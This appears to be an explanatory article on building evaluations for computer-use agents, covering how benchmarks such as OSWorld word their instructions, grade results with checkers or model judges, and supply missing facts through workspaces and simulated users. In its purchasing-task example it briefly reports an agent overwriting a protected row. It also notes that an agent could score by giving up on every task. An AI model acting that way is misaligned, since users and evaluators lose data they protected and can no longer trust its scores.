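# Designing Evaluations for Computer-Use Agents: Realistic Instructions and Reliable Grading

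## What a computer-use benchmark consists of

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does, and sometimes through code as well. The user types a request in ordinary language, such as "add page numbers to this document" or "file this expense claim", and the agent carries it out by opening menus, filling in boxes and saving files. A benchmark for these agents is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for deciding which ones an agent has completed. In the simplest case, the agent's score is the share of tasks it completed.

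A multiple-choice exam can be graded with an answer key, but a computer task changes the state of a machine, and several different changes may all be what the user asked for. Some early benchmarks relied on recordings. Mind2Web, from 2023, pairs 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites with sequences of actions from crowd workers, according to *OSUniverse* (Davydova, Jeffries et al., 2025). Xie, Zhang and colleagues objected in *OSWORLD* (2024) that recordings without a live machine assume each task has a single solution. Their benchmark, OSWorld, gives the agent a real desktop, and a program then inspects the resulting state.

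### The agent loop

The agent works in a loop. It receives the instruction and a screenshot, issues an action, receives a screenshot of the result, and issues the next action. *ComputerSD* (2026), a paper on training computer-use agents, gives an example in which the user wants LibreOffice Impress, a free slide program similar to PowerPoint, to save automatically every three minutes. The model writes that it will open the "Tools" menu and left-clicks at screen coordinates (251, 68). The next screenshot shows the open menu with an "Options" entry at the bottom, which the model clicks at (268, 467). The model needed the second screenshot to locate this entry because it was not visible in the first.

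Xie and colleagues describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. At step $t$ the machine is in a state $s_t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and issues an action $a_t$, and the machine moves to a new state $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$. The state includes everything on the machine, such as files on disk and cookies in the browser, but the agent observes only a screenshot, a text listing of the buttons and fields on the screen (the "accessibility tree"), or both. A program that grades the run isn't limited to these observations, because it can open the files directly.

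Most actions in OSWorld move the pointer, click, drag, scroll, type or press a key combination. Models issue them as short lines of Python code. Three others, WAIT, DONE and FAIL, don't operate the mouse or keyboard. The agent uses DONE to declare the task finished and FAIL to declare it impossible. FAIL is the right answer for 30 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, which ask for something the software cannot do. The loop stops when the agent issues DONE or FAIL or reaches the step limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15.

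The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the screenshots, carries out the actions and counts the steps. Scaffolds differ between evaluations. One set of OSWorld tasks on Hugging Face comes with a prompt that allows 200 steps and tells the agent not to ask for confirmation. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) extends the benchmark with ready-made tools that the agent can call by name, so it can duplicate a slide without using the menus. A score therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold.

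### One task, from instruction to verdict

Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed OSWorld task by task, illustrates the benchmark with an ordinary office chore. The user's entire instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The rest of the task consists of a starting state, the agent's run and a check.

The starting state provides what the instruction refers to. Each run takes place in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that evaluators can reset to the same condition. This one runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and already has the presentation containing "the last two slides" open in Impress. Xie and colleagues deliberately started tasks like this one partway through, because people often want help in the middle of a job. A configuration file lists the steps that set up the starting state, such as downloading a file and opening it in a particular program.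 The team spent about one person-hour per task on the starting state and about two on the check.

The run produces a trajectory, the record of its screenshots, actions, tool output and messages. *OSWorld-MCP* lists the actions from one run on the slide task by an agent with tools. The last two slides were at positions 23 and 24. The agent requested the number of slides, called the duplication tool, requested the number again, called the duplication tool three more times and saved. According to the paper, the last two duplication calls produced the copies, at positions 25 and 26. A reader could not tell from the list of calls alone whether the presentation ended up with two extra slides or four, but could find out by opening the saved file.

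That is roughly what the check does. OSWorld grades the end state only, and an agent loses nothing by reaching it through an odd route. OSWorld's documentation divides the work between "getters", functions that fetch material from the machine, and "metrics", functions that assess it. The task files on Hugging Face contain the full sequence for a similar Impress task, which asks for bold text and an underlined title on slide 1. After the agent stops, a script brings the Impress window to the front and presses Ctrl+S, so an agent that edited the slides and forgot to save them can still get credit. The script then copies the presentation out of the virtual machine, and a function named `compare_pptx_files` compares it with two reference files. A match with either is enough. In the same format the slide task would look something like this (the file names are invented):

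```
instruction   Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please.

config        download deck.pptx to the desktop
              open deck.pptx in Impress

evaluator     press Ctrl+S
              fetch deck.pptx from the virtual machine
              compare it with deck_gold.pptx  ->  1 (pass) or 0 (fail)
```

A checker is a program that inspects files, application state or the agent's answer in this way, and its verdict is pass or fail. The checker does not use the instruction in the comparison. In OSWorld's tutorial for task writers, a checker's inputs are the agent's result, the expected result and a few options. Somebody has already read the instruction, decided what it called for and built the reference file to match, so the verdict can be wrong if that person misread the instruction.

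The alternative to a checker is a judge, a language model that reads a trajectory or a result and decides whether the agent did the task. For the slide task, an evaluator could send the judge the final screenshot and a sentence describing how the presentation should look. The evaluator doesn't have to write a comparison function, but the judge may misread the screenshot.

Checkers and judges can both pass a run that didn't do the task, or fail one that did, which is a false negative. Suppose a user asks an agent to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation, A and B, and the reference file ends A, B, A, B. An agent that copies each slide in place produces A, A, B, B. The user has the duplicates they asked for, but a strict comparison returns a fail. An agent that saves the longer presentation under a new name, as a cautious assistant might, would probably fail too, because the script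 fetches the old file.

A false positive is a pass for a run that did not do the task. A checker that only counted slides would pass a presentation in which the agent had copied slide B twice and never copied slide A. It would also pass the harmless order A, A, B, B. The strict comparison rejects both presentations, so neither check grades both correctly.

### Short requests and definite end states

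The trouble with A, A, B, B comes from the instruction, not from a bug in the program. The instruction is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open something the verdict depends on, in this case the order of the copies. People give each other underspecified instructions all the time, and it mostly works because the listener has context (what the slides are for, how the last set looked) and can ask questions. A checker has only what its author put into it, so before the agent starts, the author has to choose one definite end state to test for or write a rule that covers all the acceptable ones.

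*OSWorld-MCP* words the slide task unambiguously, using thirty words instead of eleven. The user asks the agent to "duplicate the last two slides and insert the copies in alternating order", then gives the order as "original slide A, original slide B, then duplicated slide A, duplicated slide B". The list is necessary because "alternating order" could also mean A, A, B, B, with each original followed by its copy.

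The exact version makes grading much more reliable, but hardly anyone who wanted two slides copied would write it. It also spares the agent from working out what the user means, which is a large part of what people want from an assistant. The short version tests this ability, but an agent with perfect command of Impress can fail it by making a reasonable guess. Epoch AI considers this a real possibility in many OSWorld tasks. OSWorld's designers recognized both concerns. In their tutorial, they ask task writers for instructions that are "natural, realistic and clear", but permit small changes for the sake of "precise evaluation". The tutorial's sample task file also has a field that links an "abstract" version of a task to a "verbose" one.

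A designer can also keep the request as it is and make the check accept more results. A second reference file, ending A, A, B, B, would let both agents pass. But then somebody has to think of every acceptable result in advance, which is more work than it sounds. After a team of roughly ten had spent about two months repairing OSWorld, XLANG Lab wrote in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) that reliable grading takes "more human resources than we imagined". For some requests, such as replying to an e-mail, no list of acceptable results could be complete, so a benchmark that includes such a task needs a judge, or a person, to read the reply.

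### OSWorld, OSUniverse and OSWorld 2.0

Much of the evidence on how to handle this conflict comes from three benchmarks. XLANG Lab, a group at the University of Hong Kong, released OSWorld in April 2024 with partners at other institutions. Its 369 tasks run on Ubuntu and use common programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice suite and the image editor GIMP. About three quarters of the tasks stay within one application, and the median time a person needs for a task is about two minutes. Checkers grade the tasks with 134 different evaluation functions. On 28 July 2025 the lab released a revised edition, OSWorld-Verified, after working through about 300 reported problems with websites, wording and checkers. On its *OSWorld* website, the lab also allows evaluators to leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, which is why many reports give the total as 361.

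OSUniverse, from the company Kentauros AI, followed in May 2025. It has 160 tasks in five levels, named Paper, Wood, Bronze, Silver and Gold. Paper tasks only require the agent to read the screen and report an answer, within five steps. Gold tasks are long and open-ended, allow a hundred steps and may involve drawing with the mouse or playing a game in real time. Davydova and colleagues meant every task to be simple for an average office worker, and they wanted clear, precise instructions because they found OSWorld's too vague. They also wanted tasks whose right answer changes with time and place, such as a search for flights, so they had one of Google's Gemini models judge the results. Depending on the task, the judge receives the agent's answer, the final screenshot, the output of a command or the whole trajectory.

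XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 on 26 June 2026, when the best score on OSWorld-Verified had already passed 80%. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by the lab and its collaborators, describes 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, and tracing the order through e-mail and bank records. It also has to react when a new message changes the situation halfway through. Much of the information the agent needs is in the machine's files and accounts instead of the instruction. If the information is in neither place, the agent can ask a simulated user, a program that replies from a fixed set of facts about the task. The lab runs its own copies of 31 web services so that outside companies can't break a task by changing a page. Each task has an average of about 27 sub-goals, which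 earn credit separately. Checkers score most of them, and judges account for 11.53% of the total points.

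## How precisely to word the instruction

Benchmark authors disagree about whether an instruction that no real user would write is worse than one that a sensible agent can misread. Several experiments bear on this question because researchers gave agents the same tasks in different words.

### Two views of a vague prompt

Davydova and colleagues found some OSWorld prompts too vague, saying they require "massive intuitive leaps" before an agent can start. They accept that reasoning is worth testing, but think a benchmark for operating software is the wrong place for such leaps. They argue that a person given one of these prompts could ask a question or look up the steps, but the agent can do neither. A low score may then mean only that the agent misunderstood the prompt.

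The point about looking things up is doubtful, since OSWorld's machines have an Internet connection and an agent can search for how to crop a picture in GIMP. But the agent can't look up which picture the user meant, and it can't ask unless the benchmark provides a simulated user. Web benchmarks have the same problem. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports that vague instructions in WebArena, which runs on mock websites, often led agents to give reasonable answers that were graded as failures.

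Epoch AI is more sympathetic to vague prompts. People do give assistants somewhat ambiguous tasks, its reviewers point out, and a good assistant should be able to make a reasonable guess. (One of them recalled an early job under a manager who gave vague instructions for formatting presentations and was then upset with the results.)

Natural wording is easiest to justify when the agent can resolve any vagueness by inspecting its environment. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks for agents that call software tools, uses fuzzy instructions whose meaning the agent can infer with certainty from existing data or document templates. In one task, the user asks the agent to update the candidate information on a page called HR Record from a set of résumés. The user doesn't explain the format, but the agent can presumably copy it from the existing entries.

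*Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) does something similar on phones. The user asks for a post either by its title or as "a gardening post seeking flower ideas". Both versions have the same target and success criterion, so the indirect one is just as easy to grade, as long as only one post fits the description.

When OSWorld's instructions were ambiguous, Epoch's reviewers could often make a reasonable guess about what was meant, and it often matched the expected result. But they were surprised by how often making that guess was "by far, the hardest part" of the task.

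### "Align the first textbox"

In Epoch's main example, the user asks the agent to "align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right", the one on slide 4 to the center and the one on slide 5 to the left.

"Align" has two readings here. The agent could move the text to the right edge of its box, or move the whole box to the right side of the slide. One of Epoch's two reviewers found this ambiguous. The other thought "align" more clearly referred to the text.

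The slides add a second difficulty because two of them contain several text boxes in a group, which the program treats as a single object. "The first textbox" might then mean the top box in the group or all of the boxes in it. The grouping also makes it more plausible that the user wants to move the object and leave the text as it is. At this point the first reviewer considered the task fatally ambiguous. The second reviewer's best guess was still to align the text, but only in the top box of each group, which is what the checker rewarded.

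Two readings of "align" and two of "first textbox" give four possible results on a grouped slide, and only one of them passes. An agent that uses the program perfectly could easily produce one of the other three. The second reviewer seems to have relied on convention. Epoch found that reviewers who were more familiar with the usual standards for slides, images or code were less likely to call an instruction fatally ambiguous. So the task tests useful knowledge of how people in offices talk about slides. But a failing grade doesn't show whether the agent lacked that knowledge or couldn't select one box inside a group.

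In some other instructions, the user doesn't clearly ask for an action. One user complains that Chrome always opens a particular website and asks, "What should I do?" Advice would answer the question, but an agent that only gives advice fails.

### How many tasks ambiguity can spoil

Readers would disagree about which tasks are ambiguous, so Epoch estimated an upper limit instead of counting them. Human testers in the original OSWorld study completed 72% of the tasks, which suggests to Epoch that ambiguity affects no more than 28%, since the testers would also have failed tasks whose instructions were too vague for an agent. Epoch assumes that some of the human failures had other causes, such as broken tasks and a lack of motivation, so the true share could be well below 28%.

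It could also be well above, because people sometimes guess right. Let $a$ be the share of tasks with an ambiguous instruction and $g$ the chance that a tester picks the intended reading. Ambiguity then costs the testers a share $a(1-g)$ of the tasks, and this is the quantity that cannot exceed 28%:

$$a(1-g) \le 0.28, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a \le \frac{0.28}{1-g}$$

If testers always guess wrong on ambiguous tasks, at most 28% of the tasks are ambiguous. If they guess right half the time, as Epoch's two reviewers did with the text boxes, the limit rises to 56%. An agent may guess wrong where the human testers, who were college students, guessed right, so the human score doesn't firmly limit how many tasks an agent could fail because of ambiguity. The 72% human score is from the 2024 version of OSWorld, and XLANG Lab changed most of the instructions in July 2025.

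### The same tasks in different words

A more direct way to measure the effect of unclear instructions is to clarify them and run the agents again. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) did this for all 361 OSWorld tasks in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. They gave GPT-5 each instruction, a screenshot and the checker's code, and asked it to find anything the checker tested that the instruction didn't make clear. GPT-5 then rewrote the instruction, adding only the missing details and keeping it like something a person would write. The team compared runs on both versions, examined the tasks whose results had changed sharply, and corrected 25 rewrites by hand. Each model attempted every task three times.

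| Model | Average success, original | Average success, clarified | Success in all three runs, original | Success in all three runs, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

The new wording removed about a quarter of GPT-5's failures and about a tenth of Claude's and Kimi's. The rise in Claude's average was not statistically significant, nor was the rise in the share of tasks Kimi solved in all three attempts. The new wording also cut Claude's lead over GPT-5 from 12.6 points to 5.0. More than half of the apparent difference in their computer skills thus depended on how the tasks were worded, though GPT-5 may have had an advantage from following instructions it had written itself.

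Some failures plainly came from ambiguous instructions. In one task, the user asked the agent to "Make Times New Roman the default Font". GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, but the checker tested the default for the whole program. In another, the user wanted a note on a slide. Kimi added a comment, but the checker looked in the speaker notes.

Other cases have little to do with ambiguity. One user asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the checker accepts exactly three. GPT-5's rewrite changed the number to three, and success went from zero of three runs to all three. The original request was clear, and the checker was wrong. In another task, the user wants a researcher's Google Scholar entry added to a spreadsheet. The rewrite lengthened the instruction from 16 words to about 90 and included the address of the researcher's profile, so the agent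 no longer had to search for it. Success rose from 0% to 100%. Because of cases like these, the gains in the table probably overstate how much ambiguity alone had lowered success.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also classify a request to turn off "Dim screen when inactive" as ambiguous. Claude switched off the setting that controls dimming, but the checker tested a different setting, which controls how long the computer must go unused before it counts as idle. This looks more like a faulty checker than an unclear request, and wording the same request more clearly would not have helped.

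More detail doesn't always raise scores. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, tested eleven models on 169 Android phone tasks. Each task had a concise instruction, which gave the goal and any necessary constraints, and a detailed one, which listed the steps of one route that a person had verified. The models succeeded in 655 of 1,859 runs with the concise version (35.2%) and in 639 with the detailed one (34.4%). Results varied by model. With the detailed version, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rose from 41.4% to 51.5%, the small model GUI-Owl-1.5-8B fell from 23.7% to 16.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 63.9%. Ten of the eleven models did stray less often from the routes that lead to the goal when they were given the steps.

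The OSWorld rewrites mostly added a description of the finished result. The detailed phone instructions added steps to concise instructions that already contained the conditions for success. Together, the results suggest that an author should describe the result precisely and can usually leave out the steps.

A small test in *ReUseIt* (2025) seems to contradict this. On six common tasks, web agents completed 27.9% of runs with the user's prompt alone, 61.4% with a record of an earlier successful run, and 68.1% with a plan. But one of the prompts, as printed in the paper, is a request for help finding product information on a shopping website, with neither the product nor the site named. The record of an earlier run may have included those details as well as the steps.

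Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, worked in the opposite direction and removed details from clear instructions. Their tasks involve tool calls, simulated office work and code repair, and few of them depend on a graphical interface. A language model divided each instruction into pieces of four kinds and deleted one or two of them:

- the goal, or what to produce;
- a constraint, such as a budget or a cutoff date;
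- an input, such as which file to use;
- the context, such as who "the team" is.

On the tool-calling tasks, models solved 87% to 100% of the original versions at least once in three attempts, depending on the model, but only 39% to 47% of the shortened versions. Part of that drop comes from how the team selected tasks. They started from tasks that agents could solve, and they chose half of the 100 shortened versions from those that agents had failed in every trial.

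Success rates depended on which of the four kinds of detail was missing. The models solved 31% to 37% of the tasks when a constraint was missing, and 75% to 92% when context was missing, although only about a dozen tasks lacked context. Pu and colleagues also found that a vague phrase can do more harm than leaving the detail out entirely. Agents that read "the file" often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas they may notice more easily that something is missing when the detail is deleted completely. The default-font request causes the same problem because it sounds complete.

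Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can shift a score slightly. *VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) paraphrased 20 phone tasks. The score of an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro fell from 35% to 25%, while that of an agent built on a smaller model, UI-Venus-72B, rose from 15% to 20%. These are differences of two tasks and one task, so they could be due to chance.

### Tasks that are meant to be impossible

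Of the 25 rewrites that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues corrected by hand, 20 had made the task impossible to pass. In one, the user wants a dim picture made brighter, but GPT-5's rewrite asked for a darker picture because the name of the checker's function refers to a decrease in brightness.

OSWorld also includes deliberately impossible tasks, which test whether an agent says it can't do something instead of delivering a substitute. An agent could score about 8% by giving up on every task, which is a good reason to report the impossible ones separately.

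*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) defines a feasible instruction with two conditions:

$$V(q, g_t) = L(q) \wedge C(q, g_t)$$

Here $q$ is the instruction and $g_t$ is what the agent has seen up to step $t$. $L$ holds if the instruction makes sense by itself. It fails if, for example, a user asks the agent to click the delete button to save a file. $C$ holds if the instruction fits what is on the screen. It fails if, for example, the user asks for the red button and every button is blue. If either condition fails, the agent should stop.

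In one VenusBench-Mobile task, by contrast, the user asks to delete "all 3 notes" in a folder that contains four, and the agent should ask what to do. Nine agents passed an average of 4.0% of tasks with contradictory instructions like this one, compared with 23.5% of tasks with vague instructions, such as a request to extract a zip file without saying which app to use. The two categories contain different tasks, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of wording, but it is consistent with agents filling in missing details more readily than they question contradictions. Of the two agents with the best overall scores, one passed 4.6% of the contradictory tasks and the other passed none.

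OSUniverse takes a third approach in its Silver tasks, where the user can give an incorrect instruction and the agent should resolve the problem on its own. An agent that always stops, always asks or always works around the problem would therefore pass on one benchmark and fail on another. The designer has to decide which response passes and tell the agent in the general prompt, because a real user who makes a mistake wouldn't add instructions for handling it.

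It's also difficult to be sure that a task is impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a method for agents that work with a fixed set of tools. Several agents attempt a solvable task, and the researchers identify the tools that every successful run used. If $T_i$ is the set of tools in successful run $i$, these critical tools are

$$K = T_1 \cap T_2 \cap \dots \cap T_n$$

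The researchers then remove the critical tools. Every observed success used these tools, but another agent might find a way to do the task without them. This risk is greater on a desktop, where an agent that can't find a menu command may be able to write a script. If the script gives the user what they wanted, a checker that only passes agents that give up will still fail the run. A task author can reduce the risk by having the user name the application and feature they want to use.

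### Plain requests and outcome tests

In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) aims for both natural language and dependable grading, with advice drawn from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A task should describe a real problem in "language a practitioner would use", and the tests should check the outcome, not the approach. The instruction should state the goal at the start and leave the method to the agent. For example, a task should not require the text editor emacs, because vim would work just as well. The phone experiment supports this advice, since listing the steps did not improve overall success.

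A short instruction still has to be complete. Bercovich suggests imagining two experts who each write a checker from the instruction. If the task is well specified, any result that passes one checker also passes the other. Epoch's reviewers did something similar with the text boxes. One would have tested the text in the top box of each group, and the other could hardly have written a checker.

Bercovich also warns against difficulty that comes from missing information. Some task authors start with an instruction that works and remove words until agents fail. A reviewer can check for this by putting the disputed detail back. If a very hard task then becomes very easy, it was testing whether the agent knew a single fact. The default-font task is weak by this standard, because GPT-5 passed once a simulated user explained which default the task referred to.

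Practitioners write short requests because they leave out what their colleagues already know, yet Bercovich wants nothing ambiguous left to guesswork. Convention therefore has to supply the missing details. A language model that reviewed one task flagged the instruction as insufficient because a test assumed that a person is shorter than three meters, which Bercovich considers a perfectly reasonable assumption. In harder cases, an author who says that something is standard in the field has to cite an authoritative source. This rule should work well in engineering, which has many published standards, but it's less clear what source could settle which box in a group is "the first textbox".

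If the instruction still allows several reasonable approaches, either the checker must accept all of them or the instruction must be more specific. Bercovich usually prefers to change the instruction, because checkers are harder to get right.

### Comparing the instruction with the checker

These findings suggest a procedure for reviewing a task. The task writer lists every condition the checker tests, including small ones such as a file name or date format, and notes whether the instruction states each one, implies it by convention or omits it. It helps if two other people do this independently, because the writer knows the answer and may not notice what is missing. For each omitted condition, the writer can add the detail, loosen the check or drop the task. The instruction can leave out details that the agent can find on the machine.

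The slide task with the note shows how this works. Its checker looks for exactly "APP" in the speaker notes and for a purple background. Suppose that it also required one particular shade of purple and a saved file. The user could word the request in three ways:

- **Short:** Add a note "APP" to the slide and make the background purple.
- **Practitioner's:** Put "APP" in the speaker notes and make the slide's background purple.
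- **Step by step:** Choose View and then Notes, click the notes pane and type APP. Then open the slide's properties, set the background to color 800080 and press Ctrl+S.

| Condition in the checker | Short | Practitioner's | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is exactly "APP" | stated | stated | stated |
| The text is in the speaker notes | omitted | stated | stated |
| The background is purple | stated | stated | stated |
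| The background has one particular shade | omitted | omitted | stated |
| The file is saved | implied | implied | stated |

The short version doesn't make clear where the note should go, since "note" could mean a comment, a text box or the speaker notes. The task author could loosen the check to accept a comment, but then an agent could pass even if the presenter expected to read the text while speaking and couldn't. It's better to add the word "speaker", which a real user might well have said anyway.

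For the shade, the checker should change rather than the instruction. Hardly anyone would give a color code in such a request, so the checker should accept any color that people would normally call purple. The instruction doesn't need to mention saving, because the grading script can press Ctrl+S before it fetches the file, as OSWorld's scripts do. With these changes, the practitioner's 12-word version covers everything the checker tests.

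The step-by-step version leaves nothing open, but it mainly tests whether the agent can follow directions. It is still useful for a trial run, and Bercovich recommends temporarily giving the agent too much guidance to test the checker. If an agent follows the steps correctly and still fails, the author should suspect the checker.

*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) adds detail to the instructions in WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites. Two annotators went through all 643 tasks. The team changed "book" a hotel to "find" a hotel, because nobody expected the agent to pay for a room. They also changed shops that were "open now" to shops open at 10 a.m., and named the website to use in each instruction. With the revised tasks and written success criteria, annotators agreed on 95.9% of verdicts. But the rewritten hotel task still asks for a "highly-rated" hotel, so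 somebody has to decide what rating is high enough and put that in the criteria or the instruction.

Some tasks should be removed rather than repaired. In one OSWorld task, the user asks which films on the "IMDB Top 30 list" they haven't seen, but Epoch could not clearly identify which list this meant. Unless the task's author can establish that, there is no correct result to test for. Rewriting the request around a different list would create a new task.

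## Supplying what a short instruction leaves out

A request can stay short and still have one checkable answer if the agent can find the missing facts elsewhere. The request about the "IMDB Top 30 list" would have a correct result if the list were open in a browser tab, or if the user could answer a question about it. In the OSWorld 2.0 expense claim, the missing facts come from three sources: the agent's workspace, a simulated user and a message that arrives partway through the task.

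### The expense claim, fact by fact

The instruction printed in *OSWORLD 2.0* is only 110 words long, though the job took one agent 493 steps. The user attended the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 and gave a talk at Stanford, and wants the registration, flights and hotel reimbursed. The rest of the instruction is mostly about where to look and includes no amounts, account codes or employee number.

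The agent starts with the reimbursement guideline, which is already open. The guideline lists a code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare, and the documents to attach. The inbox holds the conference receipt, the flight itineraries and two Airbnb receipts. One of the Airbnb receipts lists four nights at \$461.50, a service fee of \$260.61 and taxes of \$247.38, so the agent has to pick out the total, \$2,353.99. An earlier expense report contains the employee number and cost center. The agent also compares the receipts with the two flight charges and two Airbnb charges in the bank record.

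In a talk about *OSWORLD 2.0* in September 2026, Mengqi Yuan, who co-led the project, said that an e-mail arrives partway through the task and changes a number in the claim. The agent should also notice an inconsistency that only the user can clear up. Neither the paper nor the published account of the talk identifies the number or the inconsistency.

| What the claim needs | Where the agent finds it | What settles any doubt |
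|---|---|---|
| Account codes and list of attachments | Reimbursement guideline | The user asks the agent to follow it |
| Amounts and dates | Receipts in the inbox | The total counts, not a subtotal |
| Confirmation of the charges | Bank record | Charges should match the receipts |
| Employee number and cost center | Earlier expense report | No other source has them |
| A changed number | New e-mail | The later message replaces the earlier figure |
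| The answer to an inconsistency | Simulated user | The user decides |

The details in the right-hand column leave only one correct final claim. The task keeps names, dates and amounts consistent across the workspace, and where two sources disagree, one has to take precedence. Otherwise, two careful employees could file different claims. For example, the Airbnb receipts are in US dollars but the claim is in Hong Kong dollars, so something, presumably the guideline, has to specify how to convert them.

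XLANG Lab gives the employee number as an example of information the agent must infer from hidden state. But the user says outright that the earlier report contains their "personal particulars". The task would be more natural without this hint, and just as easy to grade, because the number appears nowhere else.

The run described in the paper earned 76% of the available credit. It lost points over the location for a daily allowance and for a few missing images. The steps the paper shows include neither the new e-mail nor a question to the user, so they illustrate the workspace much better than they illustrate the other two devices.

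### Keeping a workspace consistent

OSWorld 2.0 prepares a workspace for each task, while *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026) uses one personal desktop for all 184 of its tasks. The desktop belongs to Michael Scott, the office manager from the sitcom *The Office*, who is logged in to 17 web applications with about 42,000 rows of data. The team adapted the tasks from requests in an online community for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. In one task, Michael asks what he usually tips on food delivery, which the agent can work out from his 402 past orders.

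A single specification keeps all these records consistent. For example, it has an entry for a dinner at a seafood restaurant, and a program uses that entry to write the reservation, the bank charge, the calendar event, a few web searches and an anxious message to a colleague. The reservation and the calendar event can't have different dates, as they easily could if somebody typed them separately. But a mistake in the specification can affect many tasks at once.

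At least two authors reviewed each task. They ran it on the machine and confirmed that the people and places it named existed there and that the agent could find the expected answer without outside information. These checks don't quite establish that only one answer is correct. What Michael "usually" tips could be his average, median or most common tip. Jang and colleagues give credit only for the rule that his order history supports, which is fair if all three agree. A task writer can calculate all three and, if they differ, change the orders or accept more than one answer.

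The missing facts can also lie outside the computer. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 74 hours of video from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. In one example, a user making a snack asks the agent to put the tortillas they are using in an online shopping cart, and the agent has to identify the product from the video.

For tasks like this, an author also has to check that the agent really needs the video. Chen and colleagues remove it and list the interpretations of the request that remain plausible. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of these interpretations and $\mathcal{G}_h$ is the set of acceptable results under interpretation $h$, the results that are right under every interpretation are

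$$\bigcap_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathcal{G}_h$$

If the agent can identify one of these results from the remaining information, the task has a shortcut. For example, if a shop sold only one kind of tortilla, the agent could add that product without watching anything.

The same check is useful for documents. In the expense claim, the bank charges match the receipts, so an agent could enter the correct amounts without opening the bank record. Including the bank record makes the task more realistic, but correct amounts in the final claim don't show that the agent checked the receipts against it.

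### A user who answers questions

Some information shouldn't be on the machine, because only the user has it. In another task from *OSWORLD 2.0*, a student needs help with a visa application. The program costs \$18,000, but the bank certificate on the desktop shows only \$12,000. In the run the paper describes, the agent completed nine questionnaires, noticed the gap before signing, and asked for a newer certificate. Weaker agents submitted the application without asking.

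The simulated user is a language model with a fixed list of facts. Its reply in this run caused a new problem, because the replacement certificate was in a hidden folder under a random file name and had the same account number, period and deposit date as the old one. The agent told the user that this looked suspicious. XLANG Lab rightly presents this as good judgment, but the odd folder and file name probably came from the way the benchmark delivers files. If the list of facts doesn't cover whether the certificate is genuine, the simulated user has no sound basis for an answer. An agent that then refused to submit the application would probably fail for being careful.

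To validate the simulated user, XLANG Lab prepared 20 states partway through each task and had four candidate simulators respond in each state. Human annotators judged whether each response was reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two settings of GPT-5.4 scored 100%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.83%. The lab chose Sonnet 4.6 as its simulator.

The paper says this test covered 20 tasks, which would make 400 responses per candidate. But no whole number of responses out of 400 gives 95.83%, while 115 out of 120 does. The test therefore probably covered six tasks, which is also the number of tasks the benchmark labels as requiring a question to the user. Even with no errors in 120 independent responses, the true error rate could be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. Responses about the same task aren't independent, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger.

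A more serious limitation is that a reasonable response can still spoil the test. Suppose the agent asks the student, "Is everything in order?" A helpful person might reply that the certificate is \$6,000 short, which the agent was supposed to notice itself. The simulator might also answer the same question differently in two runs, giving only one agent the fact it needs. Each answer could look reasonable to an annotator who didn't see the other.

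A stricter validation would include reworded versions of each question, some vague questions, and questions about things outside the list of facts. Annotators would compare the answers with one another and with a list of what the user may reveal at that point.

Chen and colleagues avoid most of these problems by writing the reply in advance. When a request could refer to several objects, the agent always gets the same reviewed answer to its first question, which describes the right object without naming the product on the website. The answer can't vary between runs or reveal too much. But the agent gets this answer no matter what it asks, so the benchmark measures whether the agent seeks help, not whether it asks a good question. In tasks with nothing to clarify, a question uses one of the agent's 20 steps and brings no new information, which gives agents a reason not to ask every time.

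### Messages that change the task

A message that arrives during a run can make work that was correct wrong. Chen and colleagues write this as

$$(x, \mathcal{G}^-) \rightarrow (x, \mathcal{G}^+)$$

where $x$ is the current state of the website, $\mathcal{G}^-$ is the set of acceptable results before the message and $\mathcal{G}^+$ is the set after it. The message changes the goal and leaves the agent's earlier work in place. The author has to verify both sets, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the agent made a mistake at the start or failed to correct a choice that had become outdated.

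In a purchasing task of this kind in OSWorld 2.0, an accountant's agent fills in an order form under rules a manager posted in a team chat. While the agent is working, the manager makes an exception for a camera, then raises the hardware limit from \$1,000 to \$2,000 and changes the approved vendor. The latest rules apply, so there is still one correct form, but the agent has to recheck its earlier decisions. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 missed one approval, while GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row.

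Such tasks are hard to administer fairly because agents work at different speeds. A fast agent may finish before the message arrives, and a slow one may not have reached the part of the task that the message affects. EgoUseBench therefore advances its video by eight seconds per step, however long the model takes. If the agent finishes before the user's follow-up request is due, it resumes when the request arrives.

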